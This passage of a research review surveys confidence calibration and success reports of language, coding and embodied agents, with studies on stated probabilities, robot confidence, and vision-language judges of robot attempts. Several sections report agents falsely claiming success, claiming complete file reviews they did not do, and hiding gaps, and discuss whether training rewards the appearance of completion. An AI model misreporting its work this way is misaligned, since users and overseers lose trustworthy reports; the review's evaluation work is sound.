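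Matsnev's study comes closer to embodied tasks because agents in one of its benchmarks, ALFWorld, do household jobs such as putting a clean mug on a desk. The simulator describes the scene in text, so the agents don't have to interpret images. The other benchmarks involve shopping and other websites.

Matsnev compared three ways of asking for confidence at each step, using five models and 100 tasks per combination:

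- The agent states its confidence, but the number doesn't stay in its record.
- The agent states its confidence and can see its earlier numbers.
- The agent can also see its earlier numbers, and separately rates how incomplete the user's request is.

The paper introduces the last method to help agents decide when to ask the user for missing details. Under all three methods, stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the method and benchmark.

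Part of this gap may come from the question the agent is asked. Matsnev defines the number as the agent's confidence that its chosen action moves it towards completing the task. An agent could be right to give a 90% chance that picking up a mug is a useful step, even if it completes the whole task only half the time. To test the calibration of success claims, the evaluator has to ask the agent for the probability that the goal is met.

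Matsnev concludes that the numbers are useful for ranking but not as probabilities. The ranking varied, however. These are GPT-5.1's AUROCs when the score for each episode is the last confidence it stated:

| Benchmark | Earlier confidence hidden | Earlier confidence visible |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| REAL (other websites) | 0.42 | 0.71 |

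On REAL, when earlier confidence was hidden, failures tended to have higher confidence than successes, so a user who relied on the confidence ranking would have done worse than by guessing.

The high values on ALFWorld should also be compared with episode length, because failed episodes were usually longer. A score based only on the number of steps had an AUROC of 0.96 with earlier confidence hidden and 0.98 with it visible, so counting steps worked better than asking the agent for its confidence. When Matsnev multiplied together one random number per step, the product still reached 0.92 and 0.94, because it tends to be smaller in longer episodes. Evaluators of embodied agents should report the AUROC of the step count alongside that of stated confidence.

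Asking agents to assess themselves more may also reduce their performance. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.8% and 27.0% with the other two. Matsnev attributes this to the extra reasoning required, but with about 2,500 episodes per method, differences of this size could be due to chance. An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking for a probability only once, after the agent has stopped acting.

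### Success claims checked against a database

Advani compared what agents said with the state of the system they were supposed to change. The first data set contains 9,876 customer-service conversations from eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. A program classified each failed conversation by the wording of the agent's last message:

| Domain | Failures | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
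|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The program agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 conversations. The models claimed success in 13% to 79% of their failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also act and check the result, for example on their own device, and so could contradict the agent. Advani suggests that such independent checks may reduce false claims, but only one of the three domains had them, so other differences between the domains could also explain telecom's low rate.

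The second data set comes from AppWorld, where agents operate apps for email, payments and shopping, and write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success". Advani excluded them because their status carried no information about the outcome.

The two remaining designs wrote "success" on 75.8% of the failed runs for which they gave a status (1,425 of 1,879). They used older models such as GPT-4o, so the rate may not describe current agents.

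### Reports checked against a record of the work

An evaluator can also check whether the agent's record of its actions supports the claims in its report, even when nobody can tell whether the task succeeded.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the study in which agents left most file reviews incomplete, the files fitted in each model's context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. A file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. The reports on the 774 incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

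- In 409 of these (53%), the agent claimed a complete review.
- In 213 (28%), it didn't mention the gap.
- In 152 (20%), it disclosed that the review was incomplete.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. In VIGIL, too, agents made most of their false success claims when they were not close to succeeding.

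Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents led them to cover more files. But when a review was still incomplete, agents hid this in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model.

These rates come from demanding reviews. The researchers designed the five scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and chose large, interconnected collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

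Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on real software projects, a less controlled setting. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they annotated 435 reports from recorded sessions between developers and agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established.

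Yang and colleagues classified such claims using a separate set of 339 that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69% of the set. In one case, an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, and reported that it was done, but it had sent the work to the wrong place. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

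Yang and colleagues classified 56 of the 339 claims as the same type as the plugin example, in which the agent treats a real action or check as proof of a further result. An embodied agent may similarly mistake an attempt for the intended result.

The 37% can't be generalized to all coding agents, because the sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and missing records left some claims unresolved. The breakdown by type covers only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted.

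### Does training reward the appearance of completion?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that overclaiming could come from training, which may reward agents for appearing to finish a task without a reliable check that they did. The paper describes two ways this could happen.

- **The grader cannot see the difference.** If a person or a model grades mainly the final report, a convincing false claim can earn as much as real work. An honest admission of a gap might even earn less.
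- **The difference never arises.** If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports, training cannot distinguish an agent that aims to finish from one that aims to report finishing. The two would diverge only on harder or more tedious tasks.

The researchers say that testing whether this pressure causes overclaiming was beyond the scope of their work. Yang and colleagues likewise leave the hypothesis that current rewards favour completion over faithful reporting to future training experiments.

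Some evidence suggests that training can push models to overclaim success. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity*, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete reviews. Other parts of training may still reward apparent success, as the researchers suspect, or such rewards may never have been the main cause.

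Advani's finding fits less well with the hypothesis that agents overclaim because actually completing a task takes a lot of effort. That hypothesis predicts more false claims on difficult tasks, but Advani found higher false-success rates on easier ones, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. The explanations in the refrigerator example also compete with this hypothesis. An agent that mistakes an attempt for a result would overclaim even if its training had rewarded only honest reports.

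A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, each with a different grader. One grader would see only the final report, and the other would also see the record of the work. If the copy graded only on its report overclaimed more on new tasks, while both copies completed equally many, the difference would have to come from the grading.

### What should carry over to an agent that sees only images

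False success claims do carry over, since VIGIL's agents make them often. For the other findings, the case depends on whether the cause lies in how the model judges or in what it can observe:

| Finding in language research | Should it hold with images only? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities exceed success rates | Probably, by an unknown amount | The same kinds of models judge their own work, and reading an image adds another source of error |
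| A confident report is weak evidence of success | Yes | The report reflects the agent's judgement, whatever evidence it had |
| Stated confidence helps rank episodes | Only on some tasks | It cannot help if a success and a failure produce the same images and actions |
| Seeing the finished work doesn't improve discrimination | Perhaps not | The coding estimators could not run the code, whereas a camera can show an open door |
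| Searching for faults lowers confidence | Untested | A code reviewer can open any file, but an embodied agent may have no steps left for another look |
| Solved examples improve calibration | Untested | Kadavath and colleagues tested this on single text answers, not on sequences of images |
| An independent party reduces false claims | Untested | The telecom customer could reply, while a closed refrigerator gives the agent nothing unless it looks |

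The studies of reports and records also rely on evidence that an agent that receives only images may lack. A coding agent that claims to have read a file usually has a text record of what it opened, while VIGIL's agents do not keep earlier images.

An evaluator could measure how much images affect the model's calibration by saving finished household episodes in two versions, one with camera images and one with a text description of each image. The same model would then estimate the probability that the goal was met in each version. If it were equally overconfident in both, the problem would lie mainly in its judgement. If it were well calibrated only on the text version, the evaluator should look for the cause in how it reads images.

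## Confidence measurements in embodied agents and robots

Researchers have mostly measured embodied agents' confidence before or during a task. An agent's final report depends on what it can judge afterwards, and an agent can be well calibrated at one stage and badly at another.

### Before, during and after

An agent that has to open a refrigerator may need to predict whether its plan will work, notice during the attempt if it is going wrong, and judge afterwards whether the door opened. It can make the prediction from the instruction, the starting view and what it knows about its own ability, but it has to look at the door to judge whether it opened.

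Suppose two invented agents each open the refrigerator in 60 of 100 episodes:

| | Before the attempt | After the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | States 60% every time: calibrated | States 95% every time: 35 points too high |
| Agent B | States 90% every time: 30 points too high | States 90% in 60 episodes (54 open) and 15% in 40 episodes (6 open): calibrated |

Agent A accurately predicts how often it will succeed but apparently doesn't check the door afterwards. Agent B overestimates its chances before the task but judges the result well. An evaluator who tested A only before the task, or B only after it, would conclude that the agent was calibrated.

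Over many episodes, an agent that is calibrated at both points states the same mean probability before and after, because both means equal its success rate. Agent B's mean falls from 90% to 60%, so its answers must be miscalibrated at one point or both. An evaluator can detect this without a verifier. But an agent that stated 90% at both points would pass the check even if both answers were miscalibrated.

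A robot's confidence during an attempt can refer to how the attempt has gone so far or to whether it will eventually succeed. A robot that has just dropped a mug can be certain that something went wrong and still expect to finish, because it can pick the mug up again. Studies of robots usually compare confidence during an episode with eventual success, so they measure a forecast that the robot updates as it works.

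### Stated confidence in Minecraft

Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, measured the stated confidence of agents in Minecraft, a game where players explore a world, gather materials and craft objects. They used 30 tasks: ten easy (such as finding a pig), ten medium (such as crafting a stone pickaxe) and ten hard (such as obtaining a diamond).

Before each action, the agents stated their confidence in what they perceived, such as whether they had correctly recognised a pig, and in the action they planned. Yu and colleagues checked the perception confidence against the game's true state and the action confidence against success at the whole task.

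They compared five ways of asking:

- **Plain question:** the agent gives its answer and states how confident it is.
- **Second session:** the model sees its own answer again in a new session and rates it there.
- **Step by step:** the agent reasons through the task before it rates its confidence.
- **Plan first:** the agent writes a plan and then rates its confidence in carrying it out.
- **Several alternatives:** the agent lists its best few plans and gives each a probability.

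The three agents ran on GPT-4V, OpenAI's early model with vision, and on MineLLM and STEVE, two models that their developers had tuned for Minecraft. Each cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE), followed by the AUROC:

| Way of asking | GPT-4V | MineLLM | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.27, 0.69 | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.58 |
| Second session | 0.21, 0.76 | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.32, 0.69 |
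| Step by step | 0.16, 0.83 | 0.34, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.72 |
| Plan first | 0.15, 0.82 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.67 |
| Several alternatives | 0.17, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.35, 0.68 |

Every alternative did at least as well as the plain question on both measures, for all three agents. Extra reasoning about the scene and the possible actions also helped. When GPT-4V sampled several actions, reinterpreted the scene and considered hypothetical changes to it, its error with the plain question fell from 0.27 to 0.17.

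In a separate comparison, confidence in perception was slightly better calibrated than confidence in reasoning and action (ECE 0.22 against 0.26) and better at distinguishing correct from incorrect cases (AUROC 0.79 against 0.71). A final report relies heavily on perception, but these agents rated what they saw on the way to the goal, not whether they had reached it.

Yu and colleagues then ran GPT-4V with a longer step limit and scored each level of difficulty separately:

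| Difficulty | Success rate, plain question | ECE, plain question | ECE, plan first | AUROC, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 52% | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 17% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

Planning first cut the error by more than half on easy tasks but barely reduced it on hard ones. With the plain question, calibration was worst on the medium tasks.

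GPT-4V's confidence seems to have been lower on the hard tasks. The gap between mean confidence and the success rate cannot exceed the ECE, so if the ECE values refer to task success, GPT-4V's mean confidence with the plain question was at least 58% on easy tasks and at most 50% on hard ones.

With the plan-first prompt, the AUROC in the main results was 0.82 over all tasks, higher than at any single level of difficulty in the later runs. The pooled figure may partly reflect the agent's ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. On the medium tasks, where the agent succeeded about half the time, its confidence hardly distinguished successes from failures.

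The prompting method also changed what the agents did. GPT-4V completed 74% of the easy tasks when it had to list several alternatives and 94% when it reasoned step by step. The calibration errors for different prompting methods therefore come from different sets of episodes.

### Averaged steps and few tasks

The confidence scores in the Minecraft study are averages over the steps of a task. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence at each of 99 steps and 10% at the last one, where it notices that it has no diamond. Its average is 89%. The score barely reflects the agent's final judgement, even though it can only be completed after the episode ends.

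The average can also overstate the chance of completing the task, as in the ten-step example in the previous section. Averaging may have improved calibration here by cancelling errors in opposite directions, but that would not make any single answer more reliable.

The number of scores is also small. Yu and colleagues averaged over five episodes, so each condition has 150 scores if each episode counts separately, or 30 if each task counts once. Even with 150 scores split into ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance.

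In one published experiment, the agent repeated each of three kinds of extra reasoning up to 15 times. At zero repetitions the agent does no extra reasoning, so the three errors should match, but they are 0.18, 0.23 and 0.25. Unless other settings differed, gaps of about that size between two ways of asking are weak evidence that one is better. GPT-4V's error fell by more, from 0.27 to 0.15, and the other two agents also improved.

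GPT-4V and the language models behind MineLLM and STEVE are from 2023 and are several generations older than the agents in CodeActionBench. The study suggests which questions are worth trying on a current agent, but it doesn't indicate how well calibrated the answers would be.

### When a planner should ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed a decision that comes before any movement: should the robot act on its plan or consult a person first? A user might ask for "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

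1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and proposes four next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, for an option not on the list.
2. The model picks a letter, and the system records the probability it gives to each one.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

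The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Suppose the user wants the correct option to remain in the set at least 80% of the time and has nine past scenarios. In those scenarios, the model gave the correct option these probabilities:

95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 10%

With *N* past cases and an accepted error rate ε, the threshold is the *k*-th highest of these values, where:

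k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8

The eighth highest value is 30%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50%, the metal bowl 35% and the other options 15% together, both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks. If the user had mentioned the plastic bowl and the model gave it 85%, only that option would reach 30%, and the robot would go ahead.

The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones. If so, when the probability of its correct option is ranked together with the nine old values, it is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It reaches the threshold in eight of them, so the set includes the correct option 80% of the time, or slightly more if there are ties.

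Ren and colleagues used 400 past scenarios and tightened the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for their particular sample with 99% probability. For multi-step tasks, they applied the method to whole sequences, scoring each sequence by the lowest probability given to any of its correct steps.

The guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities, so meeting the target is not evidence that the planner's own confidence is accurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its target by asking for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

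The guarantee also covers only the choice of action, so it still holds if the robot correctly chooses the plastic bowl and then drops it. To extend the guarantee to task completion, Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can carry out whatever the planner chooses, that the text describes the scene properly, and that the person helps reliably.

Their test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen shows the difference. Against a target of 85%, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. If it had claimed success whenever its plan was right, at least 11 of every 87 claims would have been false. In a test of sorting toy food on a table, the gap was only two points (76% correct plans and 74% completed tasks), so the share of false claims depends on how reliably the robot executes its plans.

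*LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether an action is feasible so that a planner's confidence better matches task success. This estimate could lower a robot's confidence that it can lift a heavy bowl, but it cannot show whether the robot then lifted the bowl.

An evaluator could apply conformal prediction to the final report instead, with "open" and "closed" as the options. The agent would answer "cannot tell" when both options remained. The past cases would have to be finished episodes in which a verifier had checked the door.

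### Reading confidence from a robot's movements

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. They aren't built to answer questions, so an evaluator usually can't ask them for a confidence estimate. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) therefore estimated confidence from the movements.

At each step, OpenVLA, one of the models they tested, chooses seven values: six for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper. It assigns a probability to every permitted value and takes the most likely one. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven chosen values. If the six motion values each have a probability of 70% and the gripper value has 99%, the robot's confidence is:

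(6 × 0.70 + 0.99) / 7 = 74%

They compare this number with how often the robot completes the task, although the model's training does not make the two agree. They expect some connection, because a robot in a familiar situation should both choose its movements with more certainty and succeed more often.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a robot's uncertainty about its actions does not reflect its chance of success. While the robot moves with nothing in its gripper, it makes no difference whether the gripper is open. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the gripper at random, the robot will have low confidence in its gripper actions even when it is certain to succeed.

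Zollo and Zemel tested 22 pairings of a model with a group of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Each pairing had 500 trials, with 50 starting arrangements for each of ten tasks. They recorded confidence before the first movement, so this part of the study tests predictions of whether the robot will succeed.

The table shows six of the 22 results. The last column is *s*(1 − *s*), the Brier score of always answering with the robot's actual success rate, *s*.

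| Model and task group | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

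The 22 calibration errors range from 0.046 to 0.381. OpenVLA's errors alone span most of that range, and its highest was on LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks. A single calibration error for a robot model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it was measured on.

In all 22 combinations, the constant answer would have had a better Brier score than the robot's confidence. The comparison slightly favours the constant, because the constant is based on the outcomes of the same trials. Still, even for models with low calibration error, the confidence scores gave a user little help in deciding which trials to trust.

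Some of the errors are underconfidence. NORA completed 96% of the Object tasks, so its confidence can have been too high by at most four points on average. Most of its error of 0.210 must come from confidence that was too low. The language agents in the previous section nearly always erred toward overconfidence.

The result depends on how the seven probabilities are combined. Taking only the highest one gave OpenVLA an average ECE of 0.251, almost equal to its average failure rate. A robot that was always 100% confident would have an ECE equal to its failure rate, so the highest probability alone probably carried almost no information.

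Zollo and Zemel also tried two corrections. The first averaged the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot acted only on the original wording. On the Spatial tasks, this reduced OpenVLA's error from 0.088 to 0.053 but hardly changed the errors of UniVLA and MolmoAct. The second used trials with known outcomes to adjust each of the seven values separately. Compared with a single adjustment for all seven, this reduced the error by almost 20% at most.

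### How confidence changes during an episode

A robot sees more as it works, so its confidence should become more accurate. In six tests with two versions of OpenVLA, Zollo and Zemel found that calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the episode, then levelled off or got worse, in some cases returning to about where it had started. UniVLA showed a similar pattern.

Confidence on successful and failed trials differed most around the midpoint, and the difference closed again near the end. Zollo and Zemel's explanation is that the score measures certainty about the next movement rather than the chance of completing the task. A robot that has knocked over a wine bottle may have no chance of putting it on the rack, yet still be sure of its next movement. Certainty about a movement is therefore least useful near the end, when an agent would write its final report.

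Averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score but generally worsened the ECE. It gave failed trials relatively lower confidence, but still far too much. Near the end of an episode, even trials in the lowest-confidence group had high confidence, though they almost never succeeded. This is another reason to be cautious about the step averages in the Minecraft study.

These results compare episodes at the same fraction of their total length, which is known only once an episode ends. A robot in use would need another way to estimate how far through an episode it is.

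Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested whether a robot's movement probabilities could predict success if a small network learned how to interpret them. The network reads the probabilities up to the current step and outputs a chance of success. Its training loss for one episode is:

(f₁ − f₂)² + (f₂ − f₃)² + … + (f_T − y)²

Here, *f*ₜ is the prediction at step *t*, *T* is the last step, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Only the last prediction has to match the outcome directly, while each earlier one has to match the prediction that follows it. What the network learns about the end of episodes therefore gradually affects its predictions at the beginning. For example, if robots usually fail after a weak grasp, the prediction should fall at the grasp and not only when the object drops.

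The results below are for tasks that the network had not seen in training. The two rows for physical robots come from arms called WidowX and Franka:

| Robot model and setting | AUROC, average probability | AUROC, trained network | Brier score, average probability | Brier score, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.364 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, physical WidowX | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.282 | 0.192 |
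| π0-FAST, physical Franka | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.294 | 0.228 |

The plain average of the probabilities did no better than chance at separating successes from failures. The probabilities became useful once a network had learned from episodes with known outcomes, though the improvement was small on the Franka arm. Half of the Franka episodes were successes, so always predicting 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

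Mammen and colleagues obtained similar results with language agents. In most of their nine combinations of model and environment, how confidence changed over an episode was more informative than a single overall probability. Predictors that used the model's internal activity did best in all nine. But Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that networks with access only to the movement probabilities sometimes did as well as those that used internal activity.

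The predictions of a network trained on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulation did not transfer well to the WidowX robot, where they had an AUROC of 0.54 and a Brier score of 0.413. An evaluator therefore could not assume that calibration in a simulator would carry over, and would need labelled episodes from each new robot and environment.

LIBERO also stops an episode as soon as the robot completes the task, so a network could learn to predict success at the last step from the episode's length alone, rather than from how the robot moved. For the AUROC, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues limited this problem by using predictions only up to the length of each task's shortest episode. The physical-robot experiments did not have this problem, because every episode of a given task had the same number of steps whether or not the robot succeeded.

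### Confidence after the last action

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a text-only study, comes close to the measurement needed for final reports. It rewarded language agents for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcomes of tasks, including household tasks in ALFWorld. Training made the stated confidence more useful as an early warning without reducing task success. But the agents mainly learned to recognise which tasks they would fail, not which attempts at a given task would fail. A final report has to distinguish between attempts, because the same agent may open a refrigerator on one attempt and fail to open it on another.

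The studies in this section asked different questions and used different kinds of confidence:

| Study | When | Source of the confidence | What it should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Before each action | The agent's stated number | The true game state, or task success |
| Ren and colleagues | Before acting | The planner's probability for each option | The correct choice of action |
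| Zollo and Zemel | Before the first movement, and during the episode | The probabilities of the chosen movements | Task success |
| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | During the episode | A network trained on past episodes | Task success |
| *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* | During the episode, in text | The agent's stated number | Task success |

None of these studies had an embodied agent state, after its last action, the probability that it had succeeded. One search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that collected such probabilities on a large set of tasks while withholding success signals, though other search terms might turn one up.

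VIGIL already meets the other conditions, so its episodes would be a good place to start. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 676 success claims on VIGIL's goal tasks. If each claim had included a probability, an evaluator could have sorted the claims by probability into ten groups of about 68. Chance alone would produce a gap of around five percentage points between confidence and accuracy in each group. The evaluator could therefore detect errors as large as those of the coding agents, which overestimated their success by 34 points or more after finishing.

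The same episodes could also show how calibration changes over time. An evaluator would save each episode at the start, at the midpoint and after the last action. At each saved point, the evaluator would ask a fresh copy of the agent for the probability that the goal will be met by the end or, after the last action, that it has been met. Using separate copies would prevent an early answer from influencing a later one. If the forecasts were calibrated but the final answers were too high, the evaluator could look for the fault in how the agent reads or checks the result.

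## Checking a claim before relying on it

An evaluator with a simulator can compare every claim with the hidden state. Someone who uses a robot at home cannot, and has to decide whether to act on a claim that the refrigerator is closed or check it first. There are four main ways to check:

| Check | What it uses | What it requires | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second look by the agent | New or earlier images | Spare steps and a view that shows the outcome | The agent sees what it expects to see |
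| A separate judge | The instruction and the images of the attempt | Another vision-language model | It accepts failures that look like successes |
| A classifier on internal activity | The agent's activations as it works | Access to the model's internals, and labelled episodes | It loses accuracy in new surroundings |
| Recalibration | The agent's stated probabilities and past outcomes | Labelled episodes | The correction goes out of date |

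### A second look by the agent

In RUIBench, the agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again. Requiring such agents to look again before reporting would at least give them some evidence.

*Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) describes a robot system that checks the result of every movement or manipulation. A verifier receives the requested action, the expected effect, and images from just before and just after the action, then returns success, failure or ambiguity. For example, if the robot tries to turn off a faucet and the water stops, that supports counting the step as complete. If the water is still running, the system starts a recovery. An ambiguous result leaves the outcome unconfirmed, so the system does not record a step as done merely because it issued the command.

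An agent can also check a claim against its earlier images. In *ROAM-Bench* (2026), the agent can search text summaries of these images and retrieve the relevant ones before it submits a completion report. If a drawer is now closed, for example, the agent could retrieve the image that shows the spoon landing inside.

An agent that moves to a new position gets fresh evidence but may still misread it. In *PInVerify* (2026), an agent views an object from several sides to check whether it matches a description. For each view, a tracker marks every attribute as matched, contradicted or missing, then weighs the views by how visible the object was. The tracker fails when poor navigation leaves it without useful views. An agent trained end to end for the same task showed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief.

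The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's critique of its own work does not by itself guarantee that its conclusions match the environment. If the agent mistook a closed door for an open one, asking it to reconsider the same image may only produce a better argument that the door is open.

### A separate judge

A separate judge is a vision-language model that receives the instruction and a recording of the attempt and decides whether the attempt succeeded. Because it did not plan the attempt, it has no plan to defend, but the agent's account could still influence it. Designers have tried several ways to limit this:

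- In *ProactiveVLA* (2026), the verifier runs separately from the planner. Its instructions rule out physical contact or a tool's "success" message as sufficient evidence. If the images show the robot touching a stove knob but not the knob turning, the verifier cannot pass the task.
- In *EVO-WAM* (2026), the model first describes the images without knowing the task, and only then judges the outcome.
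- In *NavHarness* (2026), a verifying agent answers a specific question about the outcome. If a turn should bring both a green sofa and a doorway into view, seeing only the sofa does not count.

**Accuracy across robots and tasks.** *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models as judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them recorded on real robots. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises. Guessing scores 50%.

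The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. The open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored 75% and GPT-4o 69%. Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored between 50% and 63%, and each did worse than the general model it was built from.

The results for individual sources show how much the task matters:

| Attempts | Camera views | Gemini 3 Flash | Mean of 13 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged grasping and positioning errors | One external | 90% | 72% |
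| Moving items between bins | External and wrist | 89% | 61% |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | Start and end images from three external cameras | 84% | 66% |
| Stacking, insertion and folding with low-cost arms | Overhead, front and wrist | 71% | 60% |
| Varied tasks on seven robot set-ups | External and wrist | 60% | 57% |
| Assembly on a task board | Two external and wrist | 60% | 52% |

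A source with several cameras could still be hard to judge. The assembly attempts had three views, but the outcome often depended on whether two small parts had made contact. In another case, a gripper looked like it was holding some grapes in one view, but the other two views showed the grapes still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success".

Cropping the image raised Gemini's score by about two percentage points. In this variant of the test, a model first marked the region needed to judge the outcome, and the judge then saw only that region. The crop corrected 223 judgements and made 160 correct ones wrong.

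Anyone who relies on a judge most needs to know what share of failures it accepts as successes. Balanced accuracy does not reveal this share, but it can be measured on one FailBench source that contains only failures, 30 scripted attempts at kitchen tasks. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of them (60%), GPT-4o accepted 14 and Gemma accepted 8. In a second run with settings chosen to reduce random variation, Gemini accepted 13 and Gemma accepted 11, so the rates are uncertain.

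*Guardian* (2025) reports that the specialised detector of the same name accepted 24% of failed executions and rejected 9% of successful ones, on test sets that include its developers' own. It recognised 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong state or place. It accepted 21 of the 30 kitchen failures in FailBench.

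Gemma's written reasoning suggests that it accepted some false claims because it treated success as the default and required proof of failure. The reasoning often included the doubtful point, yet the final answer was still "success". In one example, a robot dropped an apple while carrying it to a bowl. Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl, though no later frame showed this. Navasardyan and colleagues read these examples without a fixed protocol, so the examples illustrate the bias but do not measure it.

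Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found the same tendency in judges of web, computer and robot tasks, and called it agreement bias. Some judges recognised only half of the failures, and extra reasoning did not fix this. Asking the judge to state what success would look like before it saw the full attempt helped more, raising the share of failures recognised by up to 25 percentage points.

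Some specialised detectors make the opposite error and reject successful attempts. RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures in one FailBench source, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its published accuracy of 80.6% comes from a test set in which 79.7% of attempts were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well.

**Unfamiliar tasks and robots.** In October 2026, Josef Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released a judge trained on more than 52,000 robot episodes. The table compares its balanced accuracy with that of its base model and two general models:

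| Judge | Familiar robot (268 attempts) | Two unfamiliar tasks on that robot (80 of the 268) | Unfamiliar labs and robots (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| Its base model | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |

RoboJev's performance barely changed on new tasks with a familiar robot, but it fell 17 points with new labs and robots, which erased its advantage over the base model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which hadn't gone through RoboJev's training, also fell 15 to 18 points with the new labs and robots. Those attempts were therefore probably harder for any judge, and unfamiliarity can't explain the whole drop.

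The judges also received different images. RoboJev and its base model got ten frames from the main camera. For the familiar robot, they also got the last frame from two other cameras. GPT-6 Astra and Claude got four frames from the main camera. RoboJev's AUROC in unfamiliar labs was 0.776 with only final frames, compared with 0.890 with the full input. A judge of a household agent should therefore receive the sequence of frames, not just the last one.

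Some recordings don't show the outcome. Of 200 videos that robot owners had posted publicly, a human labeller could not classify 65. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy was measured only on the other 135. FailBench covers only robot arms at a table, usually filmed by an external camera. A judge that must rely on a household agent's moving camera may do worse.

### What a judge's approval is worth

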